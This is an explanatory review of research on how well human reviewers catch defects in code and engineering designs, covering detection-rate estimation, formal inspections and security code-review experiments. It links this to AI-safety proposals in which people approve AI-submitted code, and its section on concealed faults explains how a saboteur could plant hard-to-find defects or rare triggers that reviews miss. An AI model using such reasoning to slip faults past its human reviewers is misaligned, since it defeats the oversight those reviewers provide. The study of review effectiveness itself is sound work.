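# How well human reviewers verify complex software and engineering designs before use

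## How the success of a design review is measured

A design review is an examination of engineering work, usually by people other than its author, before anyone builds or uses it. Software companies review changes to their code, chip makers review circuit descriptions and layouts, and structural and aerospace engineers check each other's drawings and calculations. Reviewers hope to find the serious faults while they are still cheap to correct.

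AI has made it more urgent to know how often that hope comes true. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that programmers now spend more time reviewing code than writing it. Under one proposal in AI safety, AI systems would submit code and designs for people to approve, so safety might depend on what those people notice.

An *artifact* is the thing under review, such as a program, a chip layout, a set of calculations or a drawing. A *defect* is a property of an artifact that makes it fail its purpose or cause harm, whether or not anyone intended it. The *detection rate* is the share of an artifact's defects that reviewers find, so reviewers who find 30 of 50 defects have a detection rate of 60 percent. An *escaped defect* is one that reviewers missed and someone found later. A *false alarm* is something reported as a defect that is not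 one.

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejects every design catches every defect. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 AI language models a correct and a faulty version of each of 114 small chip designs, one version at a time. GPT-4.1 accepted under 2 percent of the faulty versions but also rejected 59 percent of the correct ones. Llama 3.3 70B called 74 percent of the faulty versions faulty but could name the real defect in only 41 percent. Anyone scoring a review therefore has to decide whether to count a correct verdict given for the wrong reason.

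### Three ways to estimate a detection rate

The share of defects that a review finds is hard to measure because, outside an experiment, nobody has a list of all the defects in an artifact. Each workaround has its own bias.

To compute a detection rate, experimenters can use *seeded defects*, which they plant or know of beforehand. The idea goes back to 1972, when Harlan Mills at IBM proposed mixing artificial defects into a program before testing it, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997). Suppose experimenters plant 10 defects, and reviewers find 8 of them along with 16 natural ones. If natural defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers also found 80 percent of the natural defects, so there were 20 and 4 remain.

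The software reliability researcher John Musa objected long ago that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes a "realism gap" in defects that a program injects automatically, since the variable names may look machine-made or the new code may not fit the logic around it. Mahmud compared planted and real defects using 42 designs that came with one of each. The 12 models together missed the real defect in 28 of 504 attempts and the planted one in 9 of 504. The planted defects were one-operator changes such as a flipped comparison, while most of the real ones came from AI code generators and were in code that looked plausible throughout.

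Using naturally occurring defects that were later found closes part of this gap, but it leaves out defects nobody has found. The record of which designs are faulty can also be wrong. Mahmud discovered that six supposedly faulty designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six made up half of the apparent misses.

The second method is to count the defects that people find after the review. For *vulnerabilities*, the defects that an attacker can exploit, *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) defines an escape rate as the share that people first discover in production, meaning in live use. The advantage of this method is that it uses real artifacts and reviewers. But the count misses defects that no one has found yet, so it makes reviews look better than they were.

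Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, give an idea of how much better a review looks when later defects are counted over a shorter period. They took 20 open-source code bases as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected the 2,457 bugs already present that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. From the pace of the fixes, they estimated that the total would reach 7,200 to 9,400 within ten years. If earlier review had caught 1,000 defects in the same code, its detection rate would be 29 percent on the 18-month count and 10 to 12 percent on the ten-year estimate.

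The count also depends on how hard people look for defects. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that a two-week search of the browser Firefox with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, later credited another model, Mythos, with 271 security bugs for the single release Firefox 150. Each discovery of a defect that an old review missed lowers that review's detection rate, even years later. The measured rate can also be too low if investigators blame a review for a defect that was introduced afterward. Paina and colleagues found that a quarter of the bugs they could trace to code in the original snapshot were not present in that snapshot.

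The third method compares the finds of two reviewers. It comes from wildlife biology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Say reviewer A finds 20 defects and reviewer B, working separately, finds 15, and 10 defects appear on both lists. B has found 10 of A's 20, which is half. If B is equally good at finding the defects that A missed, B's 15 are half of everything, and the total is

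20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two lists together contain 25 different defects out of an estimated total of 30, so about 5 remain and the pair found about 83 percent. This total is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, which is the product of the two reviewers' counts divided by the number of defects they both found.

If there are also 20 hard defects that neither A nor B can see, their lists do not change. The estimate is still 30 although the true total is 50, and the detection rate is 50 percent instead of 83. The more the reviewers' lists overlap, the fewer remaining defects the method estimates, and two people who overlook the same things will have lists that overlap a lot.

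El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated two equally able reviewers inspecting an artifact with 30 defects. When all 30 were easy to find, the typical estimate of the total was 3 percent too low. When 10 were easy and 20 were hard, it was 57 percent too low, about 13 defects instead of 30. The reviewers in the second case would have found 12 defects on average, so they would have concluded that they were nearly done when more than half of the defects remained.

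The same result appears in milder form with real documents. Briand and colleagues tested six variants of the method on requirements documents with known defects, which professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no variant was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the best had a typical error of 5 to 16 percent. Many reviews have only two inspectors, which is too few for the method to work well.

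False alarms push the estimate up. In wildlife studies, a misread genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that is never caught again. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out that such ghosts add to the counts but never to the overlap. If 5 of A's 20 reports were false alarms that B did not share, the estimate should have been 15 × 15 / 10, or 22.5.

An approach that takes less effort is to ask reviewers what share of the defects they think they found. In *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999), 30 professional engineers at Bosch Telecom reviewed code and then made this estimate. The median error in the defect totals calculated from their estimates was zero, which is surprisingly good, but individual errors could still be large in either direction. It is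 also hard to see how reviewers could allow for a kind of defect they have never learned to notice.

### What a further reviewer adds

If each reviewer finds any given defect with probability *p*, each misses it with probability 1 − *p*. When the misses are independent, all *n* reviewers miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each reviewer has a probability *p* = 0.6 of finding any given defect, close to the average that El Emam and Laitenberger cite for software inspections, one reviewer will miss 40 of 100 defects on average. Two independent reviewers will together miss 16, and five will miss about one. If the reviewers all miss the same defects, 40 will remain however many reviewers there are.

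Most teams will fall between these extremes, because some defects are harder for everyone to find. The table shows three cases in which each reviewer alone finds 60 of 100 defects. In the middle case, each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding each of 50 easy defects and a 30 percent chance of finding each of 50 hard ones.

| Two reviewers, 100 defects | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Really remaining |
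|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulty, independent misses | 36 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| Half easy, half hard | 45 | 80 | 5 | 25 |
| Identical blind spots | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The middle row is the most worrying case. The two reviewers do not influence each other, but the second still finds fewer new defects than the formula predicts, and an estimate based on the overlap between their findings misses most of the remaining defects.

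PROBE's data can be used to check directly how far real finders depart from independence. One AI model, Muse Spark 1.3, searched all 20 code bases five times. A single run found on average 15.9 percent of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. From that figure, the formula predicts that five independent runs would together find 58 percent, but the five actual runs found 26.7 percent. Mahmud saw a similar pattern when three models each judged every design five times. All five verdicts were the same in 93 to 94 percent of cases, and majority voting did not help.

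Two people differ more than repeated runs of one model do, but people who work apart still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defense program without discussing it, and ran all 27 programs on a million test cases. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply that two or more would fail together in about 126 cases, but this happened in 1,255. Several programmers, for instance, had forgotten that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders relative to the vertex of an angle. The experiment tested writing programs, and reviewing them may be different, but Knight and Leveson's explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, should apply to reviewers too.

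In tests by Yang and colleagues, the best AI reviewer caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before a change went into the code base, and 64.2 percent of those that were missed then and found later. The gap is consistent with the bugs that people miss also being harder for AI to catch, though the two sets of bugs may differ in other ways. The AI reviewer is still useful as a second reader because it caught most of the bugs that people had missed. It makes sense to choose reviewers who differ from one another, but it is a mistake to calculate their combined detection rate as if they missed bugs independently.

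### Concealed faults and trusted references

Everything so far concerns accidental defects. A *concealed fault* is a defect that someone planted on purpose and made to look harmless or accidental. A reviewer's record on accidental defects is weak evidence of how well they would catch concealed faults, because a detection rate is an average over the defects that happen to occur. In the middle row of the table, each reviewer finds 60 percent of defects overall but only 30 percent of the hard ones. A saboteur who knows which kinds are hard will plant one of those, so each reviewer's chance of finding it is 30 percent, or lower if the saboteur can find a still harder kind.

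It also matters whether reviewers have a *trusted reference*, a version known to be good that they can check the artifact against piece by piece. Knight and Leveson had one, a 28th program that had already run on several million test cases, and they counted any disagreement with it as a failure. With such a reference, a checker can spot a discrepancy without understanding what harm it would do. This is a large advantage against concealed faults, because a change disguised to look innocent still differs from the original. The reference must be correct, however, and Knight and Leveson conceded that they would have missed a fault common to all 28 programs, although they thought this very unlikely.

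Without a reference, reviewers must judge from the artifact, a statement of what it should do, and their own knowledge. In Mahmud's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged both versions of a design correctly for 94 percent of designs when it saw them one at a time, and picked the correct version for 98 percent when it saw them side by side. Weaker models tended to favor whichever version came first. Mahmud notes that reviewers ordinarily can't make this comparison, because a new design has no correct version to compare it with.

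### Finding most defects and showing that none is left

A review with a high detection rate can still often let a serious defect through. Suppose a review catches 95 percent of serious defects and a design contains ten of them. If each is caught or missed independently, the chance of catching all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. In the other 40 percent of cases, at least one serious defect goes into use, and the detection rate can't be used to identify those cases.

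One alternative to counting defects is to estimate how often users will encounter them. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) proposes a bound on the chance that a user's next encounter with a defect involves one that nobody has discovered. The bound is the number of defects encountered exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. In simulations, the average estimate never fell below the true value. This measure is closer than a defect count to what users care about, but it ignores severity, giving a software crash that loses a paragraph of text the same weight as one that causes the loss of an aircraft.

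Testing cannot establish the numbers required for the second kind. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Running a single copy until the first failure would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. In one program they discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over five rounds of repair. By their extrapolation, reaching an acceptable level would mean removing about 17 faults, and finding the last one would take 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed.

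Assuming that separately written programs make errors independently does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli consider three such programs that vote on every output once a second, each wrong once in a million times. If their errors are independent, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100. All these calculations also assume that inputs arrive as they do in ordinary use, but someone who has hidden a fault behind a rare trigger can supply that trigger at will.

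## Experiments on formal software inspection

Most of the early experiments on software review tested *formal inspection*, in which reviewers have assigned roles, prepare individually and usually meet to agree on a list of defects. Fagan set out the procedure in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), after about three years of inspections on various projects.

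### Fagan's procedure

Fagan recommended a team of four. The designer, the coder and a tester each look at the work from their own standpoint, and a moderator runs the inspection. The moderator should be a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project, with some training for the role. The inspection has five steps:

1. The team gets an overview of the design. Inspections of code can skip this step.
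2. Each member prepares alone, reading about 100 lines of design or 125 lines of code an hour. They also study which errors recent inspections found most often, along with checklists of clues for spotting them.
3. At the meeting a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and following every branch at least once. When someone recognizes an error, the moderator notes its type and severity, and the team moves on without hunting for a solution.
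4. The designer or coder fixes the errors.
5. The moderator checks that every issue is resolved. If the fixes changed more than 5 percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan recommended limiting meetings to two hours because he saw most teams find fewer errors after that. At his suggested pace of 150 lines of code an hour, a two-hour meeting covers 300 lines.

Early inspections had high detection rates. In 1975 two programmers at the insurer Aetna wrote a COBOL program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, unit testing and preparation for the acceptance test found another 8, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none. Fagan therefore put the detection rate at 82 percent. The rate was about two thirds in a systems programming project, and he later published a figure of 93 percent for an IBM project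 in Britain. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) cites claims that inspections catch anywhere from 50 to 90 percent of defects.

All of Fagan's percentages are shares of the errors that somebody eventually found, so they are upper limits.

### Where the 57 percent average comes from

El Emam and Laitenberger gave a lower figure in 1999, writing that, according to a recent literature review, inspections find on average only 57 percent of the defects in code and design documents. The review was their own earlier work with two colleagues, *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), which aimed to help companies judge whether their inspections saved enough money. They ran a simulation that drew detection rates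 at random from a range, and for each range they had to choose a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value. The 57 percent is the most likely value, which was the same for design and code.

Very little went into it. For design inspections, Briand and colleagues took the midpoint of two numbers. One was 54 percent, from a real-time software project with over 400 developers and about 700,000 lines of code. The other was an industry average published by Capers Jones, which must have been about 60 percent for the midpoint to come out at 57. For code inspections they averaged five sources:

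- the same large project, at 64 percent
- a division of Hewlett-Packard, at 60 to 70 percent
- an IBM laboratory, at 60 percent
- Jones again
- an experiment by Glenford Myers, in which 59 highly experienced professionals tested and inspected a program and the inspections found 38 percent

Fagan's 82 percent, which combines design and code inspections, appears in their survey but not among these inputs.

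The ranges around the 57 percent figure are wide, from 25 to 84 percent for design and from 19 to 70 percent for code. The simulation used triangular distributions, whose average is the sum of the minimum, most likely and maximum values divided by three. For code that is (19 + 57 + 70) / 3, or about 49 percent, and for design it is about 55 percent, so both averages are below 57 percent.

Briand and colleagues conceded that companies with disappointing inspections are less likely to publish their results, which would make their average too high. Myers's experiment, the only experiment included in the average, also produced a lower rate than any of the company figures. This would be expected if company records leave out defects that nobody has found yet, but one experiment on one program is not enough to confirm this.

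Inspection can still save time at these rates. In the simulation, finding and fixing a defect most likely took about an hour and a half by code inspection and six hours by testing. Adding code inspections to testing reduced the total time spent finding and fixing defects by 39 percent on average. Missing four defects in ten can be acceptable if another check follows, but it is much more serious when review is the last check before use.

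### Reading compared with testing

In 1987, Victor Basili and Richard Selby ran the best-known comparison of code reading and testing, using four small programs with known faults. Thirty-two professional programmers and 42 advanced students each tried three methods. In code reading, participants worked out what each part of a program did and compared the result with the *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. In functional testing, they chose test inputs from the specification, and in structural testing, they chose inputs that would make every statement run.

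The professionals found the most faults by reading, followed by functional testing and then structural testing. Among the students, reading and functional testing tied for first place in one group, and all three methods did equally well in another. Reading was best for finding faults in the interfaces between parts of a program, while functional testing found more faults in the order of execution. A reviewer who never runs the program can therefore expect to miss some faults that a tester would catch, and vice versa.

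### Teaching reviewers how to read

Fagan thought people had to be taught or prompted to find errors, and most companies have relied on checklists for this. Laitenberger and colleagues list several problems with them. Checklists are usually based on past defects, so they draw attention away from kinds of defect that nobody has recorded. They often contain too many questions and rarely include guidance on answering them. They also leave no record of the reviewer's reasoning, so nobody else can repeat the analysis.

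An alternative is scenario-based reading, which gives each reviewer a particular class of defect to look for and a procedure for finding it. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Basili tested it in 1995 with 48 graduate students in 16 teams of three. The teams inspected requirements documents, which describe what a planned system should do. Some students read ad hoc, without instructions on how to search, some used a checklist and others followed scenarios. Those with scenarios had the highest detection rate, doing better on the defects their scenarios targeted and no worse on the rest. Checklists, which many companies use, were no better than ad hoc reading.

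Later experiments only partly confirmed the advantage of scenarios. Professionals also found more defects with them, but two more groups of students did not. The experimenters suspected that those students lacked knowledge of the domain and had too much to learn at once. A pooled analysis of all five experiments favored scenarios, but the size of the benefit remained very uncertain. In another student experiment, which used differently designed scenarios, ad hoc readers found more defects than scenario readers, though differences in experience may have biased that result.

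The evidence for code comes from Laitenberger and colleagues, who tested perspective-based reading with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. In this method, a reviewer takes the viewpoint of someone who will use the document, such as a tester, and has to produce something from it, such as test cases or a diagram of which functions call which. Pairs of reviewers who read this way found more defects than pairs with checklists, and spent less time per defect. The likely reason is that writing test cases requires reviewers to read the code closely.

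### What meetings add and lose

Fagan expected the team to find most errors at the meeting. Researchers have since measured the *meeting gain*, the share of defects that someone first notices there, and the *meeting loss*, the defects that a reviewer found while preparing but that never reached the team's list. In the experiment with 48 students, the losses canceled out the gains, so combining the reviewers' individual lists without a meeting would have worked about as well.

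Estimates of the gain vary a lot. Votta studied 50 design inspections in industry and found a gain of about 5 percent, while the software engineer Watts Humphrey put the average at about 25 percent. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, found a gain of 30 percent for code inspections at Lucent Technologies. They suggest that people may prepare more thoroughly for design reviews because design defects do more damage. Design reviews also tend to have larger teams, which will find more defects before they meet.

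The measured gain from a meeting also depends on why reviewers prepare. Fagan's reviewers prepared mainly to understand the work, so nearly everything they found would count as a meeting gain. The reviewers at Lucent were already looking for defects when they prepared. Even so, a gain of 30 percent doesn't show that discussion helps, because a meeting is also a second reading of the code, and the same people might have found the same defects by reading alone for another hour or two.

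Meetings also help weed out false alarms. At Lucent, the teams dropped about 26 percent of the issues that reviewers brought to the meetings. Porter and colleagues did not know how many of the dropped issues were real defects but assumed that few were.

### Team size and the choice of reviewers

The Lucent experiment was mainly meant to test whether companies were organizing inspections sensibly. A typical release of Lucent's telephone switching software needed about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more participants, so smaller teams would save a lot of work.

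Eleven experienced developers inspected a new compiler while six of them were building it. They carried out 88 inspections over 18 months. For each inspection, the researchers randomly chose the reviewers, the team size (one, two or four reviewers) and the number of teams (one or two). When there were two teams, the code's author sometimes had to fix the problems the first team found before the second team started.

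Pairs found as many defects per thousand lines as teams of four, and both found more than a single reviewer. Two inspections by separate pairs found no more than one inspection by a team of four or by one pair. Fixing defects between the two inspections brought no reliable benefit, and for pairs it raised the typical wait from 10 working days to 20.

This is puzzling, because in the typical inspection the reviewers' individual lists of defects did not overlap, so four people should have found more defects than two. Porter and colleagues point out that teams of four dropped more of their findings at the meeting, and some of those may have been real defects. The result may also be due to chance. Only 13 inspections used four reviewers, and the number of defects varied widely from one piece of code to the next, so a moderate advantage for larger teams could have gone unnoticed.

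The experiment also couldn't produce a detection rate, because this was a live project with no planted defects and the total number was unknown. The researchers considered estimating the total from the overlap between reviewers' findings, but there was too little overlap for the method to work. Waiting for testers and customers to find the remaining defects would have taken years, and it would have been hard to separate the original defects from those introduced by later changes. The researchers instead counted defects found per thousand lines of code and assumed that all the code had been about equally faulty to begin with.

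The average number of defects found fell sharply after the first three months, but the total number of issues reviewers raised did not. Either the inspected work contained fewer serious mistakes or the reviewers were getting worse at noticing them, and the data don't show which.

In a second analysis, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) investigated what explained the differences between inspections. The percentages below are derived from the sums of squares in their statistical model.

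| Factor | Share of the variation in defects found |
|---|---|
| Size of the code | 16% |
| Part of the compiler it belonged to | 12% |
| Whether reviewer F took part | 9% |
| Whether reviewer B took part | 9% |
| Fixing defects between inspections | 1% |
| Team size | 1% |
| One team or two | under 1% |
| Unexplained | 52% |

The presence of two particular people made far more difference than all three changes to the procedure combined. Porter and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop reorganizing inspections and look for better reviewing techniques, for instance by studying how the best reviewers work.

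The conclusion is plausible, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Size and type of code mostly affect how many defects there are to find, not how well reviewers find them. The effect of code type is also hard to separate from the effect of the author, since one programmer wrote 17 of the 19 pieces of the component with the fewest defects. The researchers chose B and F from 11 reviewers after seeing the data, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Reviewer F also took part in none of the seven inspections that used a single one-person team, which may partly explain why those inspections went badly.

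At Lucent, only 13 percent of the issues that reviewers wrote down while preparing for inspections turned out to be defects that would affect how the program worked. Another 35 to 40 percent concerned style and ease of maintenance, and about half were false alarms.

### Reviewers' estimates of their own success

Selby found in 1985 that code readers could estimate fairly well what share of the faults they had found. The correlation between their estimates and the true share was 0.79, compared with 0.57 for readers and testers together.

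El Emam and colleagues tested the idea in industry with 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom. Each engineer used a checklist of 27 questions to search one of three pieces of C code, which came from working products and were 375 to 666 lines long. The programmer who wrote the code or another experienced developer had planted defects in it, and each piece contained 8 to 11 in the final count. Afterward the engineers estimated what percentage of the defects they had found. For example, an engineer who found 15 defects and estimated that this was 75 percent would be implying a total of 20.

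Although the median error was zero, a quarter of the engineers estimated the total number of defects at least 25 percent too low, and another quarter at least 21 percent too high. The percentage error is larger for the number of defects remaining. For example, if there are 10 defects and a reviewer finds 6, an estimate of the total that is 25 percent too low implies that 1.5 defects remain, when there are actually 4. Engineers with more experience of the language or the type of product were no more accurate.

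El Emam and colleagues wanted to use the estimates to decide when a second inspection was worthwhile, and found that doing so led to better decisions than never reinspecting. Never reinspecting is a weak baseline, but it was the normal practice. In a survey at Hewlett-Packard that El Emam and Laitenberger cite, more than half of the respondents had never reinspected anything, despite Fagan's rule about 5 percent.

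The planted defects were meant to resemble those Bosch usually caught in testing, so the good median applies only to familiar kinds of defects.

### Small programs, old languages and student reviewers

These experiments used small pieces of code. Those at Lucent averaged about 300 lines, and nobody at Bosch had to read more than 666. A reviewer can keep most of a program that size in mind, which is impossible for a large system, and some of the worst defects arise when two distant parts of a system are built on different assumptions. The rates of 54 and 64 percent from the 700,000-line project are some evidence that inspection still works at scale, but they include only recorded defects.

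The old programming languages used in these studies are a smaller problem than they appear. Some of Fagan's checklist questions, such as whether a program restores the processor's registers, concern work that compilers now do for most programmers. But the Bosch researchers asked for defects that compilers and similar tools could not detect, and the code at Lucent had to compile without warnings before anyone inspected it. Most of the remaining defects concerned what the program was supposed to do, and reviewers still have to look for those.

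Using students as subjects weakens some results more than others. The evidence that scenarios beat checklists on requirements documents comes largely from students, and so do the failures to reproduce it. In Basili and Selby's experiment, the methods also ranked differently for students than for professionals, so a technique that helps one group may not help the other. The Lucent and Bosch results don't have this weakness, although few of the Lucent reviewers had much experience with C++, the language they were reading.

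These reviewers also took more care than is usual in ordinary practice. The typical Lucent inspection used about 22 person-hours per thousand lines of code. At that rate, inspecting a million lines would take 22,000 person-hours, or about 11 people working for a year. Someone who approves a change after a few minutes of reading is likely to find less.

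## Experiments on finding security flaws in code review

Most organizations have replaced formal inspection with *code review*, in which colleagues read a change online and approve it, usually without assigned roles or a meeting. Vulnerabilities are hard to find this way because a vulnerable program often does everything its users want. It goes wrong only when someone gives it an input or uses it in a way that the programmer never considered, so a reviewer who checks only whether the code works may miss the flaw.

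### Thirty hired reviewers

In an experiment published in 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to search a small web application for security problems. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three types. In *SQL injection*, an attacker types a fragment of database language into a form, and the program passes it to the database as part of its own command. In *cross-site scripting*, an attacker gets a site to send a hostile script to other visitors' browsers. In *cross-site request forgery*, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request to a site where the visitor is logged in.

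None of the 30 reviewers found all seven vulnerabilities, which makes a high detection rate unlikely. If each reviewer had an 80 percent chance of finding each flaw, about six of them should have found all seven. The result is consistent, however, with the 57 percent average quoted for inspections. At that rate, a reviewer would find all seven only 2 percent of the time (0.57⁷), so 30 reviewers could easily all miss at least one.

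The same arithmetic shows how many reviewers a team would need for a 95 percent chance of finding all seven flaws. If reviewers miss flaws independently, the team needs six reviewers at a detection rate of 57 percent and 14 at 30 percent. It would need more in both cases if reviewers tended to miss the same flaws.

Finifter, one of Edmundson's co-authors, also describes the experiment in a dissertation, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*. Reviewers' effectiveness was low, varied a lot, and did not correlate with experience or education. With only 30 reviewers, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so experience may still help somewhat, but it is a poor guide for choosing one reviewer over another.

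Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the apparent difference in skill may therefore come from how readily people report a suspicion. A company that hired the reviewers who found the most vulnerabilities would also get many false alarms to sort through.

### A textbook flaw and an unfamiliar one

Edmundson's reviewers knew they were looking for security problems, but everyday code reviewers are often not told to look for them. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested what reviewers find without that instruction. They recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, and did not tell them the study was about security. The participants reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations.

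Each person received one of two versions, both of which used input without checking it. One pasted an employee's ID straight into a database query, which allows SQL injection. The other accepted any whole number, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one. Programmers can prevent both flaws by checking the input first, and neither takes deep security expertise to understand. But SQL injection appears in textbooks and even a popular web comic, while the unchecked number has no famous example.

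Of the 80 people whose code allowed SQL injection, 52 noticed it, or 65 percent. Only 14 of the other 66 noticed the unchecked number, or 21 percent. (The paper's text says 18 percent, but its table gives these counts.)

Lack of effort doesn't explain the gap. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug affecting an unusual case, and 49 percent of the SQL injection group found it, compared with 56 percent of the other group. People who found the bug were no more or less likely to find the vulnerability.

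Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number, only 7 did, so 45 of 66 people never found it.

The experiment can't show exactly how much the warning helped, because nobody got a second look without one. Some of the 20 new finds may have come from reading the code twice. But nobody reported the ordinary bug on the second reading, although 70 people had missed it the first time and at least some of them must have looked again. This suggests the warning changed what people were looking for.

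It also led some reviewers to the wrong problem. Eight people who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. A team that counted only whether a reviewer had raised a problem would have recorded these reviews as successes.

### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

A later experiment by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, avoided the problem of the second reading by randomly assigning people to different instructions from the start. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java code that registers users of a web service. This time everyone's code had the same two vulnerabilities:

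- When a database error occurred, the program wrote the failed query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password.
- The program protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data. MD5 is so fast to compute that attackers can try huge numbers of guesses.

One group received no special instructions. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same security instructions plus a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven chosen to fit the code.

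| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instructions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instructions and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instructions and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The effect of the instructions is very large for a single sentence, but Braz and colleagues describe it misleadingly. They write that reviewers with security instructions were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. That can't be literally true for MD5, since eight times the 21 percent detection rate without those instructions is more than 100 percent.

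The figure of eight is an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't. The 41 people with security instructions and no checklist each had two flaws to find, which gave them 82 chances in total. They found 44 flaws and missed 38, so their odds were 44/38, or about 1.16. The group without instructions found 8 and missed 58, so their odds were about 0.14. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 8.4.

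The plain ratio instead compares the detection rates, which were 54 percent with instructions and 12 percent without, so instructed reviewers were about 4.4 times as likely to find a given flaw. The ratio is 2.9 for MD5 alone and 15 for the password in the log. The 15 is very unreliable because only one of the 33 uninstructed reviewers noticed the password. If one more had, the ratio would have been about 8.

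The same correction applies to the vacation code. Braz and colleagues wrote that reviewers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection than the unchecked number, but they were about three times as likely, since 65 percent found the SQL injection and 21 percent found the unchecked number.

Even with instructions, reviewers missed nearly half of the flaws in a short piece of code. The instructions might also help less in practice, though neither experiment tested this. Participants who are told that an experiment concerns security will probably assume there is something to find. Developers who see the same reminder on every change may soon start to ignore it, because most changes contain no vulnerability.

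Braz and colleagues also did not report how many false alarms the reviewers raised in either experiment. Given the pattern among Edmundson's reviewers, the instructions may have increased false alarms too. If so, part of the gain came from reviewers being more willing to object.

### Why the checklists did not help

The general checklist was a shortened version of one from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security. Both checklists contained items that pointed toward the two flaws, and participants who left items unanswered got a warning before they could finish. Neither checklist did significantly better than the instructions alone. Checklists also did no better than unguided reading in the earlier experiments on requirements documents.

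Even with a tailored checklist of only seven items, 22 of 41 people missed the password in the log and 13 missed MD5. One participant said they had considered the choice of algorithm and judged MD5 to be a good one. A checklist can prompt a reviewer to check whether the encryption is strong enough, but a reviewer who doesn't know the answer may get it wrong. Some other participants read the checklist only after finishing the review, and some ignored it.

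Braz and colleagues conclude that "less is more" and that companies should prefer simple instructions to checklists. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the instructions help. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment would have missed a real improvement of 20 percentage points around half the time. Everyone with a checklist also had the security instructions, so the results don't show whether a checklist would help reviewers who had no other reminder about security, which is arguably the more common situation when a company introduces one.

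Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 said it had helped. One, for example, had overlooked what the program was writing to the log and went back to check after reading the relevant item. A checklist may help some people while distracting others or giving them false confidence, which would leave the average unchanged.

### Attention, knowledge and familiar patterns

Braz and colleagues showed participants the flaws at the end of each experiment and asked why they had found or missed them. Among those without security instructions, the most common reason for missing the password in the log was that they had focused on something else, such as the structure of the code. For MD5 it was lack of knowledge. Three people said that finding such a flaw was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment. If the people doing that assessment assume code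 review has caught the obvious problems, nobody will look for them.

Participants gave these explanations just after learning what they had overlooked, so the explanations may not be accurate. An instruction to think about security raised the detection rate for MD5 by about 40 percentage points, nearly as much as for the password in the log, which suggests that lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. Some participants presumably knew that MD5 was weak but weren't thinking about it. Others could look it up once they became suspicious, as one did on Google, provided they knew what to look up.

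It did much less for the unchecked number in the vacation code. Understanding that flaw takes no special knowledge, but reviewers have to think of asking what would happen if someone entered a negative number, and nothing in the code prompts them to. In the other version, a database query assembled from pieces of text alerted many reviewers. One wrote, "whenever I see an SQL statement, I consider the possibility of injection." They were recognizing a pattern they had seen before, which is much easier than inventing an attack.

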